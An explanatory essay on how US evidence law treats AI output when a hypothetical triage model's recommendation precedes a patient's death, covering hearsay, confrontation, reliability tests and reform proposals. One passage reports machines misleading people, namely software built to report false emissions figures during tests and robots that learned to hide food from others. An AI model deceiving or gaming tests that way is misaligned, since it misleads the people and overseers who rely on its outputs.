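# Cross-examining an AI system about a life-or-death decision

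## Cross-examination, and how an AI system reaches a decision

In cross-examination, the opposing side questions a witness to expose errors, bias, gaps or lies. This assumes that the witness is a person who saw, did or decided something and can answer for it in court. But people no longer make some life-or-death decisions alone. Software estimates which patients will survive, steers cars through traffic and helps armies select targets. When someone dies after such a decision, a court may want to question the software as it would question a doctor or a driver. How far it can do so depends on the law of evidence and on how the software gets from its inputs to its output.

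### What cross-examination tests

The drafting committee's notes in the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2013), the rules for US federal courts, list three things a court has to weigh in a witness's testimony: perception, memory and narration, meaning how clearly the witness puts things. Some writers add sincerity. For example, a nurse who testifies that a patient refused a ventilator may have misheard, may be remembering a different patient, may be saying "refused" when the patient only hesitated, or may be lying to protect a colleague.

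The legal scholar Laurence Tribe drew these weaknesses as a triangle, which Temple Law School's *Hearsay* explains for trial lawyers. One side runs from the witness's words to the witness's belief, where ambiguity or insincerity can mislead. A second side runs from the belief to the fact, where perception or memory can be faulty. A cross-examiner can challenge the testimony on any of these four points.

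Cross-examination questions are effective partly because of the courtroom setting. In *California v. Green* (1970), a drug case whose main witness changed his story, the U.S. Supreme Court set out what a defendant gains when a witness has to appear. The witness speaks under oath, which impresses on them the seriousness of the matter and exposes them to a penalty for perjury. They must submit to cross-examination, and the jury can watch their demeanor. The justices recalled the 1603 treason trial of Sir Walter Raleigh, in which statements by a man named Cobham were a crucial part of the evidence. Raleigh had a written retraction from Cobham and wanted him in court, but the judges never called Cobham, and Raleigh was convicted.

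The effectiveness of cross-examination is less certain than its reputation suggests. The jurist John Henry Wigmore called it the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". *One Memorable Cross-Examination Lesson* (Epstein, 2024) cites both that praise and a rival description of an engine that works better in theory than in practice. The drafting committee wrote of the "belief, or perhaps hope" that cross-examination exposes a witness's failings. *Evidence Based Hearsay* (2023) argues that jurors handle secondhand statements better than the law assumes, and that the real value of cross-examination is the dignity of being able to look one's accusers in the eye and question them. Tests on software may well uncover an error, but it is hard to see how they could give a grieving family that dignity.

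### What has a counterpart in a machine

*Machine Testimony*, a 2017 law review article by Roth, describes how a machine can mislead a court in ways that resemble the failings of a witness. Its designers can make it report falsehoods, which resembles insincerity in a witness. Volkswagen engineers, for example, programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions figures during pollution tests. A system can also learn to mislead without anyone intending it. In one experiment, robots learned to hide the location of food from other robots.

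A machine's output can also be unclear, as a witness's narration can. Roth imagines an eyewitness who is "damn sure" of an identification and who, under questioning, would explain that this means about 80% sure. A diagnostic program that outputs that a patient "most likely" had some condition also leaves the listener to guess the probability. The machine counterpart of a witness's faulty perception is analytical error. In the late 1980s, a design error in the software of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to massive overdoses for six people.

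Roth argues that a machine has no real equivalent of memory loss or a dishonest character. A hospital can lose its records of what a machine did, but that is the hospital's failure. The oath has no equivalent either, because a program can't be imprisoned for lying. A program also has no face for a jury to watch.

Lawyers have usually dealt with this by questioning a person instead. Edward Cheng, a law professor interviewed in *How to cross-examine a machine in court* (Entman, 2019), thinks this often misses the point. A laboratory technician on the witness stand is unlikely to remember one sample among thousands, and what matters is whether the laboratory's procedure is sound. Roth similarly argues in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* that machine output can have flaws that cross-examination cannot expose, and that the rules of evidence offer too few other ways to look for them.

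### The triage case

In a hypothetical case, an 81-year-old patient arrives at a hospital with pneumonia and poor lung function. The doctor on duty has to choose between intensive care and an ordinary ward. Staff enter the patient's record into a triage model that the hospital licenses from a vendor. Its output is a recommendation against intensive care, with a short explanation that cites age and lung function. The doctor follows the recommendation, and the patient dies on the ward three days later. The family sues both the hospital and the vendor.

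The family's lawyer can put the doctor on the stand, and probably an engineer from the vendor. Neither of them produced the recommendation.

### From inputs to an output

Two kinds of model could have produced it. One is a risk-scoring model, which turns facts about a person into a number. In its simplest form, it is a weighted sum. Developers collect records of past patients with known outcomes, and a program adjusts the weight of each fact until the sums fit those outcomes as closely as possible. For a new patient, the model multiplies each fact by its weight and adds the results to a starting value. It then converts the total, *z*, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

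Suppose the starting value is −1, each year of age above 60 adds 0.05, and poor lung function adds 1.2. The patient is 81 and has poor lung function, so the total is −1 + 1.05 + 1.2 = 1.25, which corresponds to a 78% risk of death. With healthy lungs the total would be 0.05, or 51%. If the hospital refuses intensive care above 70%, the patient would not have been refused without the lung finding. Anyone who has the weights can check this with a calculator.

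People still made choices that shaped that calculation. Somebody set the threshold at 70%, and Roth points out that designers of diagnostic software have to decide how many false alarms and how many misses they will tolerate. The weights also depend on the records. A model is more likely to draw a wrong inference if it learned from few examples or is used on patients unlike those in its examples. If the records held few people over 80, the weight for age may be little better than a guess for this patient.

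The triage model is the other kind, a language model, which produces text. Its input is the patient's record and the vendor's instructions, in the form of a long string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers set the model's billions of weights by training it on enormous quantities of text, and no single weight represents age or lungs. The model uses these weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one token, adds it to the string and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Many models first produce a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text that becomes part of the input for the answer.

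The program usually picks each token by a weighted random choice, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the recommendation depends on one token, and the token leading to "no intensive care" has a probability of 0.55 while the token leading to the opposite has 0.45, then about 45 runs in 100 would favor intensive care at a temperature of 1, and about 40 would at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the program picks the more likely token every time.

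At temperature zero, a system should in theory give the same answer every time, but some randomness remains. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes this randomness, which comes from the computing system, from the randomness that designers choose by sampling. Computers round numbers off, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and on a busy chip that order depends on what else is running. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on token probabilities in four fairly small models. The effect was significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. A close decision, such as 0.55 against 0.45, falls within the sensitive range, so another customer's query on the same chip could conceivably change the result.

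Doctors have seen such reversals in clinical questions. Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, put four short hospital cases to six AI systems, five times each. In one, the systems had to decide whether a 72-year-old woman with a high risk of stroke and a recently treated bleeding ulcer should restart her blood thinner before going home. Three systems favored restarting in most of their runs, and three favored waiting. Two of the six gave the opposite of their usual answer in two of their five runs. None of the systems pointed out that the cases were uncertain, and the most consistent one answered in a terse, authoritative style that could hide the doubt. Tone, which is about the nearest thing a language model has to demeanor, was therefore a poor guide to how uncertain the cases were.

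Landon and colleagues ran those tests in spring 2025, and newer results look steadier. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, a 2026 study of knee-replacement cases, each pair of the three runs agreed on 95.1 to 96.6% of 408 classifications. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* reports only limited variation when GPT-5 repeated its clinical cases. The comparison is not quite fair, because Landon and colleagues chose questions on which doctors themselves disagree, while the knee-replacement study had the model sort clinical cues under set labels. Whether to admit a frail 81-year-old to intensive care looks much more like the questions Landon and colleagues asked.

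### Why the route can be hard to see

Lawyers and engineers often speak of a "black box". The more exact term is an opaque model, an AI system whose path from input to output people cannot trace because it is secret, too complex, or both. Anyone who has the weights can follow how the simple risk score above is calculated, but if the vendor treats them as a trade secret, the family sees only "78%". A judge can remove that kind of opacity by ordering the vendor to disclose the weights.

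A disclosure order helps much less when the obstacle is complexity. The vendor could hand over every weight in the triage model, and the family's expert would have billions of unlabeled numbers. In *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the manual that the Federal Judicial Center distributes to US federal judges, Baker and Hobart (2025) warn against taking the word "learning" too literally, because the machine is mostly doing statistics. The weights may contain no chain of medical reasoning for an expert to find.

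Because the model samples its output at random, even someone who understood it completely could give only the odds of each recommendation. To know which one the doctor saw, a court needs a record of that run. The software also changes over time. Baker and Hobart cite an estimate that Google adjusts its search algorithm 500 to 600 times a year, and they add that for many AI applications today's algorithm will differ from tomorrow's. By the time the triage case comes to trial, the hospital may be running a different model.

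### Who made the decision

A hospital can use a model to advise a doctor, who examines the patient, weighs the advice and decides. It can also let the model in effect decide, with a doctor signing at the end, or let it act alone. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, a 2026 study, tested a way of sorting cases by how closely repeated runs agree, in which cases above a threshold go to an "autonomous stream". At one threshold, with five runs per case, 49.4% of cases went to that stream, and the system was right in 98.9% of them, with three errors.

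A cross-examiner can get less from human witnesses as the AI system takes over more of the decision. A doctor who weighed the system's advice can defend their own reasons, but one who merely signed off on it can testify only to having done so. If the system acted alone, the only people to question are those who built it, bought it or set it running.

A doctor's signature doesn't show whether the doctor weighed the model's advice or simply approved it. Baker and Hobart want judges who use AI in their own work to ask whether an algorithm, a human or some combination of the two made the decision, and to make sure the answer is recorded. The same question applies in a hospital. In the triage case, the hospital will call the model an adviser. The family will ask how long the doctor spent on the record and how often doctors there go against the model. If they almost never do, the signature is weak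 evidence that the doctor made the decision.

### Evidence of a fact, or the subject of the case

The law treats an AI output differently depending on why it is before the court. Sometimes a party offers it to prove some other fact, as when a prosecutor uses a breath-test reading to prove that a driver was drunk. The court then has to decide whether to believe the output, and rules about absent speakers may apply. The rule against hearsay generally excludes a statement made outside the hearing if a party offers it to prove that what it says is true. The confrontation right lets a criminal defendant in the United States face and question the witnesses against them. Whether either rule covers a machine's output is disputed.

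In other cases the parties are disputing the AI decision itself, and the hearsay rule mostly does not apply. According to the drafting committee's notes, a statement that matters only because someone made it is not hearsay, because its truth is not at issue. The committee gives the example of a carmaker that canceled a dealer's franchise and produced customers' letters of complaint to show why. The letters could help show the carmaker's reason whether or not the complaints were fair.

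The family in the triage case is in much the same position. It offers the recommendation to show what the doctor saw on the screen and acted on, not to prove that the patient was beyond help. The confrontation right does not apply because nobody is on trial for a crime. The family's problems are instead in discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand documents and data from the other, and in liability law, which determines who has to pay for a harm and what the injured side must prove.

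A single output can serve both purposes in one trial. Suppose the hospital argues that any mistake it made did not affect the outcome, and cites the recommendation as proof that the patient would have died in intensive care as well. The hospital is then asking the jury to believe the model, and the family has good reason to ask why the jury should.

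## Whether an AI system can be a witness

The family's lawyer in the triage case might ask the judge to allow questioning of the model in court. A clerk could load the patient's record, type in the lawyer's questions and read the replies aloud. A judge might allow this as a demonstration, but it would not be testimony, which US evidence law reserves for people. Courts have largely exempted machine output from the rules about absent speakers, so an AI system's output can reach a jury even when nobody is in court to answer for it.

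### Who may testify

Under Rule 601 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, every person is competent to be a witness unless another rule provides otherwise. Older law excluded people with criminal convictions, people without the required religious beliefs and anyone with a stake in the outcome. The drafters of Rule 601 chose to admit nearly all of them and let the jury decide whom to believe, but the rule still covers only persons. The family's claim in the triage case rests on state law, so state law would also determine competence, but many states have modeled their rules on the federal ones.

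Rule 602 limits witnesses to matters of which they have personal knowledge. The triage model never saw the patient and received only text that staff had typed, so it is more like someone who has read the file than an eyewitness. A driverless car's camera system comes closer to having perceived an accident. Advice about intensive care looks more like expert opinion than an eyewitness account, and expert witnesses don't need firsthand knowledge, but they must still be competent witnesses.

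Rule 603 requires an oath or affirmation in a form that impresses the duty to tell the truth on the witness's conscience. The drafters kept the form flexible so that atheists and children could comply. A language model can output the words of an oath. Those words would become part of its input and could change its later answers, as any added text can, but there is little reason to think they would bind it as a promise binds a person.

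A legislature could make AI systems legal persons, as it has done with companies, though that alone would not allow them to testify. A company can sue and be sued, but it testifies only through people.

### Why machine output is not hearsay

A person therefore has to bring the model's output into court, as a printout or in testimony. The hearsay rule would usually stop a nurse from repeating a colleague's remark as proof that the patient was beyond help, but not from reporting what a program put on the screen, because Rule 801 defines a "statement" as something a person asserts.

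A border case shows how courts apply this definition to software. Border Patrol agents arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado in a remote area near Mexico on a dark night in 2003, and prosecutors charged him with illegal reentry. He testified that he had still been in Mexico and that the agents must have crossed the border by mistake. One agent had recorded the position on a handheld GPS. Prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a tack at those coordinates, clearly north of the border. The defense lawyer could ask the agent whether she had recorded the coordinates correctly, but not how the tack got there, because she hadn't made it.

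In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), Judge Kozinski accepted that a labeled tack on a Google Earth image makes a claim about the world. If a person had placed the tack by hand, it would have been classic hearsay, like an X labeled "hidden treasure" on a paper map. The trial record did not show how the tack got there, so the appeals judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth themselves and got an identical tack. Because the program had worked out the location without human help, the claim was the program's and was not hearsay, which covers only statements made by people.

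The judges had in effect rerun Google Earth, and this settled the matter because the program puts the same coordinates in the same place every time. But a judge who typed the patient's record into the triage model again might get the opposite recommendation.

Kozinski cited five other federal appeals courts that had taken the same view of machine statements. The Federalist Society's *Pennsylvania Supreme Court Holds GPS Data Is Not Hearsay* reports that Pennsylvania's highest court agreed in *Commonwealth v. Wallace* (2023), a case about location data. Courts have begun to apply the same reasoning to AI. In *Malia LLC v. State Farm* (2025), an insurer relied on a wind report from a system that combined storm models, radar data and artificial intelligence. The policyholder objected that the report was hearsay, but a federal court in Tennessee rejected the objection because the report contained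 machine-generated data.

*Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?*, a post on the lawyer's blog internetcases, warns against reading that decision too broadly. If a person gives a language model factual claims and the model rewords them, the output is arguably still that person's statement. In the triage case, if the model's explanation repeats a nurse's note that the patient "did not want machines", the nurse is the source of that claim, and the hospital would still need a hearsay exception for it. The recommendation itself is different, because no staff member had made it before the model did.

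A machine's accuracy doesn't affect whether its output counts as a statement. Kozinski acknowledged that a machine can malfunction, give inconsistent results or be tampered with, but he treated these as problems of authentication, the requirement that a party show that its evidence is what the party claims it is. For a machine, this means showing that it is reliable and correctly calibrated and that its input was accurate. A programmer or a regular user of the program could testify to that. Lizarraga-Tirado's lawyer had objected only on hearsay grounds, so nobody had to show this.

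Welton (2024), in *Meaningful Machine Confrontation*, objects that courts direct defendants to authentication while overlooking how low its threshold is. The objection seems fair for an opaque model. A regular user of Google Earth can say that it places tacks correctly, because anyone can compare them with the ground, but a doctor who regularly uses the triage model can't say whether it was right to turn patients away from intensive care, because nobody can observe what would have happened to them there.

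### The right to confront a witness

The confrontation right applies only in criminal trials, so the triage case needs a variation. Suppose prosecutors charge the doctor with manslaughter. To prove that the decision caused the death, they offer a "survival report" that police obtained from a second AI system, which concludes that the patient would probably have survived in intensive care. The doctor wants to question whoever is behind the report.

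In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court tied a defendant's right to confront witnesses to "testimonial" statements, roughly those that stand in for testimony at a trial. Prosecutors can use such a statement from an absent witness only if the witness is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine them. Under later decisions, whether a statement is testimonial depends on its primary purpose. A 911 caller who describes an attack in progress is mainly asking for help, so a jury may hear the recording even if the caller doesn't testify. What a victim tells the police afterward is testimonial because it mainly supplies evidence.

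The Court then applied this to laboratory reports. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors in a drug case offered analysts' sworn certificates that a substance was cocaine. The Court held that the certificates served the same function as live testimony, so the analysts had to appear. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the Court held that prosecutors could not introduce a report on a driver's blood alcohol by calling a scientist who had neither signed it nor performed or watched the test.

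In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected one way of avoiding those decisions. An analyst who had tested suspected drugs no longer worked at the laboratory, and a colleague gave an opinion at trial based on the analyst's notes and report. Arizona's courts had reasoned that the notes served only to explain the colleague's opinion. The Supreme Court held that if an expert repeats an absent analyst's statements to support an opinion, and the statements support it only if they are true, the prosecution is using them for their truth. The Court left it to the Arizona courts to decide whether the notes were testimonial.

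In each of these cases a human analyst had put a result into words. Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted in a separate opinion in *Bullcoming* that the Court had not decided whether a state could introduce raw data from a machine together with an expert's testimony, and it still hasn't. But according to Welton, lower courts have almost universally held that defendants have no constitutional right to confront machine-generated evidence unless it also contains a human operator's testimonial statements.

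A human specialist who had written the survival report for the police would have to testify. Because software wrote it, prosecutors can argue that there is no witness to call. They could also call an expert who agrees with the report, and the doctor's lawyer could cross-examine that expert about his or her own reasoning. *Smith* would prevent the expert from passing on an absent colleague's conclusions. It is unclear whether it also limits an expert who passes on a program's conclusions, because *Smith* concerned a person's statements.

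### The gunshot report in *Weeden*

A Pennsylvania case shows how courts deal with the absence of a human accuser. In December 2018, two women and a child were driving away from Angelo Weeden in Pittsburgh when they heard four gunshots, two of which hit their car. Police found no physical evidence of gunfire at the scene, and two witnesses said Weeden had been with them that evening. Prosecutors introduced a report from ShotSpotter, a network of microphones whose software locates and classifies loud noises. The report placed two gunshots near the spot the women described. The detective who presented it had not helped prepare it and did not know whether a human had reviewed the data. The jury convicted Weeden, and the judge sentenced him to 10 to 20 years.

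Weeden argued that he could not cross-examine whoever made the report. The trial court answered that it had hardly been wrong to deny him a witness "who simply does not exist". An intermediate appeals court agreed that cross-examination was impossible, because a computer system had generated the report automatically.

In *Commonwealth v. Weeden* (2023), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld the conviction for a different reason. Chief Justice Todd compared the data to a 911 call. The system had collected them within seconds to help police respond to a possible shooting, so their primary purpose was not to prove a crime. The report was written more than six months later, when the prosecution was well under way, but Todd considered this no more important than the date on which someone copies a 911 recording to a disc. The decision therefore does not establish that a machine can't be a witness,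 and the hearsay objection was no longer before the court.

Justice Wecht, in a separate opinion in *Commonwealth v. Weeden* (2023), agreed with the result only because Supreme Court precedent required it. ShotSpotter has trained employees listen to each recording before it alerts the police. The report in Weeden's case contained three recordings but listed only two gunshots, which Wecht took as a sign that an employee had adjusted the count. So there was an employee Weeden could have questioned, but the law did not require the prosecution to call that person. The report also included the company's warning to use it only for initial investigation and to check it against other evidence, such as shell casings, which police had not found.

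Wecht's criticism is hard to answer if the aim of confrontation is to test evidence. The primary purpose test can exempt a weak report from cross-examination because someone needed it quickly, but it can't exempt a careful laboratory certificate. It would probably also exempt the triage model's recommendation, since the hospital obtained it to treat a patient. That reason would not apply to the survival report, which the police wanted as evidence, so a court would have to decide the question that Todd could leave open.

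In 2026 the same court held that a ShotSpotter alert, combined with other factors, can justify an arrest, as Hall reports in *Pa. Supreme Court rules in case centered on controversial gunshot surveillance system* (2026).

### Examining the machine

Several legal scholars want to close this gap, but they disagree about whether a defendant needs a person to question or better access to the machine. Roth favors access, arguing that the hearsay rule would be hard to adapt to machines because it is built around the oath, physical presence and cross-examination. Roth also argues that the rule already keeps out a great deal of useful evidence, and that people turned to machines partly because human witnesses are so fallible.

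Roth would instead give juries the information they need to judge whether a machine is credible. Lawmakers could set rules for how a system is designed and operated, as they do for breath-alcohol machines. Before trial, the defense could run the system with different inputs, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to an expert. The defense could also obtain the system's earlier outputs on the same subject, as it can sometimes obtain a human witness's earlier statements. Judges could instruct juries on a machine's weaknesses or require other evidence to back up its output.

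These safeguards would let the doctor's expert enter the patient's record into the police's system, change one fact at a time and see whether its conclusion changes. That would probably reveal more than an hour spent questioning the officer who typed in the record. Roth also argues that a machine can be a "witness" under the Sixth Amendment, and that the right to confront it should mean a real chance to challenge its credibility. But courts have not accepted this, so the doctor would depend on legislatures and the judge for these safeguards. The doctor would also have to pay the expert.

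Welton adds that the kind of access has to fit the technology. ShotSpotter's software learned from examples to tell gunshots from other noises, so Weeden might have learned little from its source code but could have learned a lot from its error rate. One Massachusetts police station reported that the system worked less than half the time. For PopStats, a program that calculates statistics for DNA matches, defendants may have needed the code itself. In 2015 the FBI discovered an error that had been in the program since 1999 and affected thousands of cases. A New Mexico court has nevertheless rejected a confrontation challenge to PopStats, on the grounds that a computer's mathematical output can't be testimonial.

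Edward Cheng and Alexander Nunn went further in *Beyond the Witness* (2019). They divide evidence according to whether it comes from a person's individual judgment or from a standardized process. Cross-examination suits evidence from a person. For evidence from a process, they propose broader pretrial disclosure, tests of how often the process gives wrong answers, and a new version of the hearsay rule that would let opponents examine the process directly. They also think *Melendez-Diaz* was wrongly decided, because the drug analysis was a standardized process.

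*Beyond Cross-Examination*, a reply in the same law review, supports most of these reforms but rejects the division behind them. The certificate in *Melendez-Diaz* contained both a machine's result and a chemist's sworn assurance, including that the machine had been properly calibrated, cleaned and maintained. Cross-examination may be a poor way to test that assurance, but the assurance should still be tested, by demanding the maintenance logs. Human testimony can also depend on a process. The way police arrange a set of photographs influences which suspect an eyewitness picks, and a jury may learn more from a video of the procedure than from the questioning of a sincere but mistaken witness.

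Another point in the reply counts against relying on error rates alone. Tests on known samples can show how often DNA software links the wrong person to a sample, but they can't so easily show whether a reported likelihood ratio of 10 trillion, a measure of how strongly the evidence points to someone, is off by a factor of ten. Similarly, if the survival report gives the patient a 70% chance of survival in intensive care, no later event can show whether the true figure was 70% or 40%, because the patient never went there.

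Cheng and Nunn's plan would therefore give the doctor records and error rates for the police's system. But a defendant facing a conventional laboratory report would lose the right to question the analyst, and with it the chance to discover a skipped step or a made-up result. The reply's approach would avoid that loss by basing what a defendant receives on what the jury needs to know, whether the evidence came from a person, a machine or both.

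### A person who answers for the machine

Coleman argues in *Human Confrontation* (2026) that if a machine's output serves as testimony, prosecutors should have to produce a live person to answer for it, and that access to the machine is never enough. If no suitable person exists, the judge should exclude the output. If human analysts had to appear for their reports but nobody had to appear for a machine's, police would have an incentive to avoid confrontation by replacing analysts with machines. Coleman also argues that facing one's accuser has a dignity that code can't offer, even if it never makes a mistake.

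Coleman calls this person the "proximate witness" and suggests four considerations for choosing one:

- involvement in creating or operating the system, or in producing the evidence in the case
- knowledge of how the system works and how often it errs
- ability to speak for the whole process, not just one step
- responsibility for the process or its result

For a fully automated DNA test, Coleman would accept a laboratory analyst who actually reviews the final report, has the time and authority to reject it, and takes responsibility for it if they approve it. Because many defendants never demand confrontation, a laboratory could run most tests automatically and repeat a test with a human reviewer when a defendant does demand it.

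The proximate witness can be compared to the substitute scientist whom the Supreme Court rejected in *Bullcoming*. Coleman answers that a substitute takes the place of a better witness, while the proximate witness is the best human witness available. That answer works for a fully automated test, but it could also give laboratories a reason to automate the analyst's job and then send a supervisor to court.

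A more serious objection comes from Roth's work. Human experts often do little more than read out a machine's result, and their presence can make the result look tested when nobody has examined the machine. The doctor could ask a police analyst how the survival report was produced and how often the system is wrong. If the system is an opaque model, though, the analyst could not explain why it reached its conclusion about this patient. Coleman concedes that proximate witnesses won't be able to answer everything and sees some value in making them admit this to the jury. Jurors who hear that nobody can explain a report might well discount it, but they might also remember the confident professional who stood behind it. Coleman also mentions a stronger version, in which the defendant could question both the human and the machine, and that would meet much of Roth's objection.

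The proposal would help someone in Weeden's position less. Coleman keeps the Supreme Court's distinction between testimonial and other statements and leaves open how it applies to gunshot detection alerts. As long as courts treat these alerts as calls for help, the prosecution would still not have to produce the reviewer.

### Extending the hearsay rule to AI

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, identifies a gap in the rules of evidence, according to the abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). The rules already require expert witnesses to show that the AI tools they rely on are reliable, but no rule squarely prevents a police officer with no technical expertise from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. A proposed federal rule to treat machine output like expert evidence did not survive its public comment period.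 Bellin would instead expand the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI, so that witnesses generally couldn't repeat them in court.

Bellin's proposal would help the doctor by keeping the survival report out unless prosecutors found an exception that let it in. Prosecutors can now offer the report unless the defense finds a ground for excluding it. Unlike the confrontation right, the hearsay rule also applies in civil cases. Under the proposal, if the hospital offered the triage recommendation to prove that the patient was beyond saving, the family could object to it as hearsay.

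Much would depend on the hearsay exceptions. Bellin considers the existing framework surprisingly well suited to sorting good AI evidence from bad, but some exceptions would need substantial adaptation. Courts admit remarks that people make in the shock of an event partly because they have had no time to invent a story, and that reasoning doesn't apply to a language model. The exception for business records is a bigger concern. It covers diagnoses and opinions that an organization routinely records in its work, and a hospital that runs every admission through a triage model could argue that each recommendation is such a record. An opponent can still defeat the exception by showing that the source is untrustworthy, but the dispute then returns to how well the model works.

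Courts would also need to know what counts as AI. In a recorded interview that includes Ahern and Fu, Roth warns that attempts to agree on a definition quickly run into trouble. Bellin's rule would presumably cover a chatbot's answer but not Google Earth's tack. A weighted-sum risk score is harder to classify, because its arithmetic is simple but its weights come from data.

Changing the hearsay rule would not by itself create a constitutional right, but it would weaken one common argument against such a right. In *Lizarraga-Tirado*, Kozinski dismissed the confrontation claim in one sentence because the tack was not hearsay. If AI statements were hearsay, a court would have to ask whether the survival report was testimonial.

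### AI output as its owner's admission

One hearsay rule already helps people who sue organizations. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party can use the other side's own statements against it, even if the speaker never testifies. An organization has little basis to object that it could not cross-examine itself. The rule covers a party's own words, statements it has adopted as true, statements by people it authorized to speak, and statements by its agents and employees about matters within the scope of their work. The speaker does not need firsthand knowledge.

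Suppose the triage model's log contains a line that never appeared on the doctor's screen: "Likely to benefit from intensive care; beds limited." The family would want the jury to believe that the patient was likely to benefit. Under the *Lizarraga-Tirado* approach, the line is not hearsay because it is not a person's statement, so the family would not need Rule 801(d)(2), which covers an opposing party's statements. The family would still have to authenticate the log and answer any objection that the model is unreliable.

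If Bellin's proposal became law, the family would need an exception or exemption, and an obvious one to try would be the admission rule. It may be hard to argue that the model was the hospital's agent, even though companies now sell AI systems as "agents", because the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US agency law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The family would have a better argument that the hospital adopted the recommendation the doctor saw. If the hospital told staff to follow the model, or the doctor copied its reasons into the chart, the family could argue that the hospital had made those words its own, though this argument is weaker for a log entry nobody read.

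A court could also skip the question of agency and treat the output as the company's own words, as it would a printed notice. This seems most convincing for a customer service chatbot, which a company puts on its website to speak to the public on its behalf. It is less convincing for the triage model, because the vendor built the system and the hospital supplied the patient's details, so each could attribute the output to the other.

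US courts do not appear to have settled whether an AI system's output can count as an admission by its owner. A Canadian decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), addressed a related question, although it concerned liability and not evidence. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and held the airline responsible for what the chatbot had told him. A US judge who took the same view could easily admit a chatbot's words as evidence against the company that deployed it.

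The admission rule lets a party's statement be used only against that party, so the hospital could not use the rule to introduce the triage recommendation in its own defense. If the hospital wants the jury to believe that intensive care would have been futile, it will have to give the court some other reason to trust the model.

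## What an AI output must show before a court admits it

The hospital in the triage case offers the model's recommendation as proof that intensive care could not have saved the patient. Before a medical expert could give the jury that opinion, the judge would have to decide whether the expert's method was sound enough. US federal law has no clear equivalent requirement for an AI output offered without an expert. A committee of judges and lawyers has worked on the problem since 2023, but its draft rule is not in force.

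### The expert reliability test

For most of the twentieth century, US courts followed *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which an appeals court excluded a murder defendant's results from an early lie detector that measured blood pressure because the technique had not gained general acceptance in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a dispute over whether a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court held that Rule 702 had replaced the *Frye* test in federal courts. Judges in those courts must now examine the method themselves. Under *Daubert*, they may consider whether it has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it errs, what standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it.

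Under Rule 702, the party offering an expert must show that four things are more likely than not true: the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and it reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that a 2023 amendment wrote that burden into the rule because many courts had been letting weak experts testify and leaving it to the jury to discount them.

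Several states, including New York and Pennsylvania, still use versions of *Frye*. The choice between *Frye* and *Daubert* could matter a good deal for the triage model. Under *Frye*, the hospital would point to how many other hospitals use such models, but such models can be widely used without much evidence that they are accurate. Under *Daubert*, wide use still helps, but the judge would also ask for an error rate.

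Courts have already applied these tests to experts who relied on AI. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts the federal rules, collected several examples for its May meeting. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York trust dispute, an expert used Microsoft Copilot to check his damages calculation. He could not recall his prompt or say what sources Copilot had used. The court ran the same prompt through Copilot repeatedly, got a different figure each time, and found no evidence that the program was reliable. In *Jackson v. NuVasive*, a patent case, a federal court in Delaware excluded an expert's opinion partly because he could not explain how a commercial tool had calculated its scores.

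### Output without an expert

Both experts failed because they had to vouch for the software. The hospital could avoid that by not calling an expert. A technician could testify that he entered the patient's record and printed the result, or the hospital could file a written certificate under Rule 902(13), which lets a party authenticate computer output without a live witness. To authenticate the printout, the hospital needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. Rule 702 requires much more, but it applies to witnesses, and no witness here is offering an opinion.

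Furman calls Rule 702 "not clearly applicable" in this situation, and that caution seems right. A judge could still object that the technician is in effect giving expert opinion, which Rule 701 bars ordinary witnesses from doing. The Justice Department told the committee that judges can already demand an expert under their general power to control how parties present evidence. Roth told the same meeting that a judge could equally well admit the conclusions of phone-analysis software through an ordinary witness, with no reliability test. The outcome would depend on the judge.

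The family does not face this problem, because it is not offering the recommendation as true. It would be pleased to prove the model unreliable.

### Draft Rule 707

The Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2025) released a first version of Rule 707 for public comment in August 2025. Under this version, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert had to meet Rule 702's four requirements if the same content would have to meet them when it came from a witness. It exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as a thermometer. Unlike Bellin's proposal to treat AI statements as hearsay, the rule would have had courts judge the output by the method that produced it.

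The committee received 59 comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

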